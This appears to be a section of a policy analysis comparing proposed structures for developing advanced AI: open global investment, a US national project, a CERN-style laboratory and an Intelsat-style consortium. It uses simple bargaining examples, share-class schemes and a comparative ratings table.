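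Parties can also place some of the benefits with a third party for later release. In the first example, the declining side needs another 0.26 to keep the peace. The rising side could give assets worth that much to a third party now, for release to the declining side next year, because the declining side can't rely on a promise. The rising side would end up with 0.56, well above the 0.36 it could expect from a fight. An AI company might do this by placing shares in a foreign trust. The arrangement fails if the rising side will be strong enough next year to take the assets back.

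Benefits that add to the recipient's power need more care. If one state sends another advanced chips in return for joining an agreement, each delivery strengthens the recipient's position in the next round of bargaining. Powell finds that this needn't cause a fight as long as no single concession shifts the balance of power too much. If fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake, the threshold is again about 11 percentage points. That favours many small deliveries over one large one, but it also lets the supplier threaten to stop them over an unrelated dispute.

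Members are less likely to leave as soon as their prospects improve if they lose something by leaving. A member could quit Intelsat at three months' notice, but it lost its votes the day it gave notice and normally still owed its share of the cost of contracts already authorized. The 1922 naval treaty required two years' notice, and one country's withdrawal ended the treaty for all of them. A country that left therefore couldn't benefit from the others' restraint, and the others had two years to prepare, which was useful when a battleship took several years to build. In an AI agreement, a notice period would help only if the departing state kept to the limits until the period ended and inspectors could confirm that.

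A fixed penalty also becomes less effective as the stakes rise. In the earlier pacing example, keeping the terms was worth 10 to a state. If leaving becomes worth 11, a penalty just over 1 keeps the state in, but if leaving becomes worth 30, the penalty has to exceed 20. Setting it that high from the start would discourage states from joining, and might lead an unhappy member to cheat in secret instead of leaving.

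Intelsat's 1971 agreement let members set up separate satellite systems without leaving, provided they first consulted the organisation, whose recommendations weren't binding. Regional systems competed with Intelsat in the 1980s, followed by fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. Its slow loss of customers did little harm to the world's telephone service. But an AI pacing agreement with the same clause would let any member start a separate training programme after six months of consultation.

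## How do the proposed structures for building advanced AI compare?

Agreements on limits do not settle who should build advanced AI. That choice also affects incentives, because a project's owners want it to succeed and those left out have a reason to compete with it. The four proposals that have received the most attention are companies open to investors from every country, a project run by the US government, a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN, and an international consortium modelled on Intelsat.

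### Open global investment

Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies build AGI, investors anywhere can buy their shares, and the host government sets safety rules while promising not to take the companies over. Bostrom calls the version with a single leading company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, and doesn't choose between them.

In OGI-1, the host government would help one company get well ahead. It could offer subsidies and tax breaks, waive antitrust law so that the company could buy competitors, and deny competitors advanced chips or licences. A company with a big lead could pause to work on safety without losing that lead. But every other developer would lose its independence, and customers would face a monopoly. OGI-N avoids both problems and is much closer to the present market, but the companies would still be racing each other.

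In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits but carry different numbers of votes: one for Class A, ten for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone in the world could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B and Class C. Founders and other key parties might receive Class C. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but these weights could concentrate votes heavily. If Class C made up 1% of a company's shares and Class A the rest, Class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

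Bostrom would let a single country own up to perhaps 20% of the company. In that example, if China bought the full 20% as Class A shares, it would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes.

Governments would control the project mainly through regulation. The host government could ban an unsafe product, stop work on more advanced models until they met a standard, and vet technical staff to guard against spies. Other governments could set rules for products sold in their own countries. Both the company and its host government would have to approve a dangerous system, which Bostrom describes as a kind of dual veto. If there are several companies, though, one that refuses may lose the business to another.

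Parts of this structure already exist. Alphabet and Meta have long sold shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November 2026. But Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the general votes, so a country that owned 20% of the company's Class A shares would have about 10% of those votes and could not outvote the founders.

OpenAI hasn't listed its shares. Altman said in September 2026 that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" and cited safety work, according to TechRadar's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO*. Bostrom also sees reasons for a developer to stay private, since a listed company has to disclose more to its competitors and may have to explain to Wall Street why it gave up billions of dollars in profit on ethical grounds.

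### Protecting the company from its host

Investors, especially foreign ones, need some assurance that the host government won't take the company once it becomes valuable. Bostrom would start with public pledges not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Political leaders would repeat these pledges from time to time, and laws and treaties could make them harder to break. The company could also lobby, put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies and build data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize those centres if the host government broke its pledges.

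These measures work better together than alone. In the earlier example of a promise to investors, the state could gain 600 by seizing an asset and would lose 80 in future investment. Moving half the asset abroad would cut the gain to 300. A 75% chance that courts would undo the seizure would cut the expected gain from 600 to 150. Neither measure alone would bring the gain below the 80 the state would lose, but both together would cut the expected gain to 75.

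A model is easier to seize than a factory, however, because the host country needs only one copy. If the company trains its models there, it can't protect them by storing other copies abroad.

Bostrom's most unusual suggestion would give other countries some power over the host's computers. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to sign messages sent at regular intervals to data centres in the host country. The data centres would run only as long as enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not.

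A host would give up a great deal by accepting this, because six foreign governments could stop its most valuable industry, perhaps in the middle of a war, or threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. The scheme might not protect the foreign governments either, because the machines would be on the host's soil and its engineers might find a way to keep them running when the messages stop.

Influential shareholders are a simpler protection. If senior politicians, rich families and pension funds own shares, they will lose money in a seizure and can campaign against it. Multinational companies similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors in countries with unreliable courts. But like a government stake, these holdings could weaken support for safety rules.

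Voters may also care less than politicians do, because the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, so most people would lose little in a seizure. OpenAI has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). This would give most Americans more to lose, but it would do nothing for foreign shareholders.

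### How equal would ownership be?

Bostrom argues that OGI would be fairer than a US national project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Credit Suisse estimates that the coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Shares are distributed more unequally than wealth overall, at least in the United States, where the richest 1% own 54% of public shares but only about 35% of all wealth. Bostrom therefore puts the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

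For the national project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. When one group shares everything equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that group's fraction of the population. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so the coefficient is about 0.96. OGI is somewhat more equal by this measure, and taxes on the company's profits would spread the money further.

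The estimate for OGI assumes that ownership of AI companies would follow the same pattern as share ownership in general, but founders and early investors usually own far more of their companies than this pattern implies. The comparison also doesn't distinguish profits from control, although share classes can separate them. If seven founders held 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the remaining votes followed the pattern of world share ownership, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the national project. OGI would then no longer spread control more widely than the national project, though it might still spread profits more widely.

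The figure for the national project is generous too, because it assumes that the public would control a secret programme. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after President Roosevelt's death.

### Would shares stop a rival from racing?

A rival state that owned shares in the leading project would profit from its success, and so would powerful people in that state who had invested their own money. Bostrom concedes that this incentive isn't enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects today, but thinks it might reduce their urgency or scale.

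Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it. A foreign company is building it, with a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would leave everyone with nothing. A rival state could spend 5 on its own project, which would have a 30% chance of winning but would raise the risk of catastrophe to 40%. The company offers the state 20% of AGI's value if it doesn't start that project. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, to the state. Competing is worth 0.6 × 30 − 5, or 13, so the state accepts.

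If the race carried only a 10% risk, racing would be worth 0.9 × 30 − 5, or 22, and the state would refuse the offer. The state would also race at a 40% risk if it could keep its shares, because it would get 100 if it won and 20 if the company won. Racing would then be worth 0.6 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) − 5, or 21.4.

| What the state is offered | Holding back | Racing at 40% risk | Racing at 10% risk | Risk above which it holds back |
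|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No shares** | 0 | 13 | 22 | 83% |
| **20% if it doesn't race** | 18 | 13 | 22 | 23% |
| **20% whatever it does** | 18 | 21.4 | 34.6 | 48% |

Unconditional shares weaken the temptation to race, as Bostrom expects. At a 40% risk, they cut the gain from racing from 13 to 3.4. But they don't ensure restraint unless a race is very dangerous.

In Bostrom's illustration, a country's citizens can buy Class B or Class C shares only if the country has accepted the framework for responsible AI. They can buy Class A shares either way, so a country that raced would lose votes but keep its dividends. The company would need the power to cancel a state's shares to make the dividends conditional too. Other investors might see cancellation as expropriation unless the sale contract stated the terms and a neutral body decided whether the state had broken them. The arrangement would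 also need a way to discover secret projects, which requires the same inspections as a treaty.

A state would normally also have to pay for its shares. If it had to pay more than 5 for shares worth 18, it would do better to race from the start. But once it had paid, it couldn't get the money back by racing, so it would keep the shares and not race. A high price can therefore deter a state from joining without making it less likely to comply once it has joined.

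The most serious difficulty is that shares pay only money, while governments also want security. Bostrom acknowledges that the host might refuse to export its most capable systems, and rivals could fear this even if they trusted the host to respect their property. If only half of the prize in the example came as profits, the shares would be worth 9 and the state would race. It would also race if the whole prize were profit but it thought the host was more than 28% likely to confiscate its shares.

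### A US national project

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) defines an AGI effort of this kind by its massive funding and strategic urgency, with roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Such an effort wouldn't have to gather scientists at a remote site, as the Manhattan Project did.

Some advocates, among whom Bostrom counts the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, see a contest with a similar project in China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman distrusts the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Palantir's Alex Karp argues that AI developers could face liabilities so large that only the government could absorb them. TechRadar notes that he has a commercial interest, because Palantir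 sells software to businesses that want to keep their data in-house.

A national project does not need the consent of developers or investors if the law lets the government take over their companies. It still needs the researchers, who can resign, and a great deal of public money. It would also remove one of OGI's two vetoes, since the government would be regulating itself.

Public ownership does not guarantee caution either. CoinGape reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A national project under a president with that view would probably go faster than some of the companies it replaced.

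US officials disagree about whether the government should own stakes in AI companies. Trump has said he might take such stakes, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answered "I hope not" when an interviewer asked about government ownership, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Michael also warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power, but he would rely on existing laws to prevent it.

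Rival states would have the least reason to accept this structure, because they would get neither profits nor votes. In the example, a state with no shares holds back only if a race carries more than an 83% risk of catastrophe. Allies have reason to be cautious too. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries' cooperation on atomic energy should continue after the war. But a law Congress passed in 1946 ended it, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

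### A CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN in the 1950s to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe very different institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a laboratory that would lend computing power to large research projects, another that would train frontier models for the benefit of society, and a third that would study only how to understand and control AI. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that results could also vary widely depending on whether the laboratory built on existing companies, whether it replaced other projects or worked alongside them, and who sold its inventions.

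The case for all three is that public money creates different incentives from private money. A company gains little from safety research that its competitors can use for free, while governments can pay for it because everyone benefits.

A safety laboratory easily meets the participation condition, since members give up only their contributions. For the same reason, it doesn't restrain anyone. It could still help indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sacrifice less by pacing themselves when safety research advances faster.

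A laboratory that built frontier models would be much harder to create. Bostrom doubts that any version governments could agree on now would be large enough to take a commanding lead. Without a ban on frontier training elsewhere, it would be one more competitor. It might also be too slow to keep up with companies, and it would have trouble keeping secrets if its staff came from many countries and some had diplomatic protection. CERN doesn't face that problem because fundamental physics has few dangerous secrets.

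*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the laboratory could securely transfer its models to licensed organisations in each member country, which would sell access to the models or adapt them for local uses. Members wouldn't depend on the country that hosted the laboratory. But each copy would give thieves another target, and a member that left might keep its copy.

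The main advantage of a joint laboratory is its appeal to other great powers. Bostrom accepts that some states might close their own projects in favour of one, though they would never do so for an American company, even if they could buy shares in it. CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967 and gave Russia observer status from 1991 to 2022. This shows that rivals can share research, but it is weak evidence that they would share a technology that might decide a war.

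### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought considers Intelsat a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought philosopher William MacAskill, contains a draft treaty. Members would invest in a joint project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Members would also ban frontier training outside the project.

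The United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first four already share intelligence with the United States, and the others are essential to the supply of chips. All countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

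Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight. But if companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only equity that carried votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two-thirds. It could then meet the vote requirement alone, and only the need for the founders' agreement would constrain it.

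MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock one unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled the computer might still be able to copy the model.

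In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. Under a milder version, each founding country would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own share. Destroying those chips would hurt a country that broke the agreement, but might not stop it.

The United States would gain foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and partners to share the cost. If it refused to join, allies could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines, or to sell them to China. MacAskill admits such threats seem unlikely today, but expects countries to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and they could lose all influence. The other founders would join because the alternative is an American project in which they have no say.

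Money could be an obstacle. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants his proposed project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Those runs would put the project far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments, but they would speed up AI in the meantime, a trade he thinks is worthwhile. Someone who wanted to start limiting the pace of AI development now would probably disagree, especially since the project's members might accelerate together and then fail to agree on when to stop.

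The draft uses both incentives and penalties to win rivals' cooperation. China could join as a later member, and the draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. Countries would get access to the project's models, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty, if they didn't attack members and got permission before training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Countries that didn't meet both conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

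China's free share of the profits would have little influence on its decision. If every country were in good standing, China would get about 0.9% of the equity. In the earlier example, that share is worth 0.8, compared with 13 for racing, so the harm to China from lost trade would have to exceed 12 to change its decision. China could buy a larger stake, but the United States would still control most decisions.

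The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years may be far too long if the United States stops needing its partners soon after AGI arrives.

A reader of Forethought's earlier report on Intelsat raised a different objection, that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Both would strengthen the case for leaving AI to regulated companies. Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it doesn't currently plan to pursue most of this work further.

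### Objections to OGI

OGI would protect the fortunes of the founders and early investors who started the AI race. Critics object that these people put everyone else at risk, and that society shouldn't reward them with an enormous windfall, let alone with shares that carry 1,000 votes each. Bostrom replies that they invested their time and money under the existing rules, which creates a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

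This answer is more convincing for past investors than for future ones. A promise that no government will seize the winnings makes entering the race now more attractive. A windfall tax that took effect before people invested, or legal liability for dangerous incidents, would make entry less attractive without breaking a promise to anyone.

Others object that wealth shouldn't determine who has influence over the future of humanity, as it would under OGI. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and decide democratically how to vote. But a poor country's government would have to take the money from schools or hospitals. MacAskill's consortium does better on this point because it would give every country in good standing some free equity.

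A third complaint is that OGI would change very little. Bostrom agrees that the present situation approximates it, but regards this as a strength. Developers and investors already accept most of the terms, courts have long experience with property rights, and nobody has to wait for a treaty. The model also gives people a reason to resist changes that would make things worse, such as nationalization.

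That is a strong argument about participation, but the measures that would most reassure foreign investors and rival states, such as foreign keys to data centres, are also the ones a host government has least reason to accept. Without them, OGI is much like today's market, including its race. A host could adopt OGI-1 to end the race at home, but only by shutting out developers who would have supported OGI-N. Bostrom accepts that OGI would presumably be the wrong choice for anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether.

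### The structures side by side

The ratings below are judgments about whether each actor would have reason to join the arrangement and keep its terms, and whether those reasons would last. They don't measure safety or fairness. OGI here means the version with several companies, and the CERN-style laboratory means one that builds frontier models.

| | OGI | US national project | CERN-style laboratory | Intelsat-style consortium |
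|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Good: they keep their companies and can raise money worldwide | Poor: they lose their companies, so the government would probably have to compel them | Poor: they face a publicly funded competitor, or a ban on their own frontier work | Mixed: the chosen contractors get very large training runs, but the rest have to stop frontier training |
| **Investors** | Good: they can own part of every listed leader, if they trust the host | Poor: they may get compensation but lose future profits | Poor: governments own the results, and existing AI shares could lose value | Mixed: they can buy equity in the project, but without votes |
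| **Host state** | Mixed: it collects taxes and can regulate, but has to limit its own powers | Good: it has full control, though it pays the whole cost | Poor: it gives up its lead and shares its secrets | Mixed: it shares the cost and controls ordinary decisions, but partners can block major ones |
| **Rival states** | Mixed: they can share the profits, but gain little security and may keep their shares while racing | Poor: they get nothing and have reason to fear the result | Mixed: they get a real say, but still have reason to race without a ban on other projects | Mixed: they get access to AI and some equity, but under US control |
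| **Durability** | Mixed: property law is well established, but the host has more to gain from seizure as the company grows | Mixed: the host can continue alone, but rivals have more reason to attack as the project advances | Poor: members can leave with what they have learned and start their own projects | Mixed: shared control makes a takeover harder, but the US may stop needing its partners |
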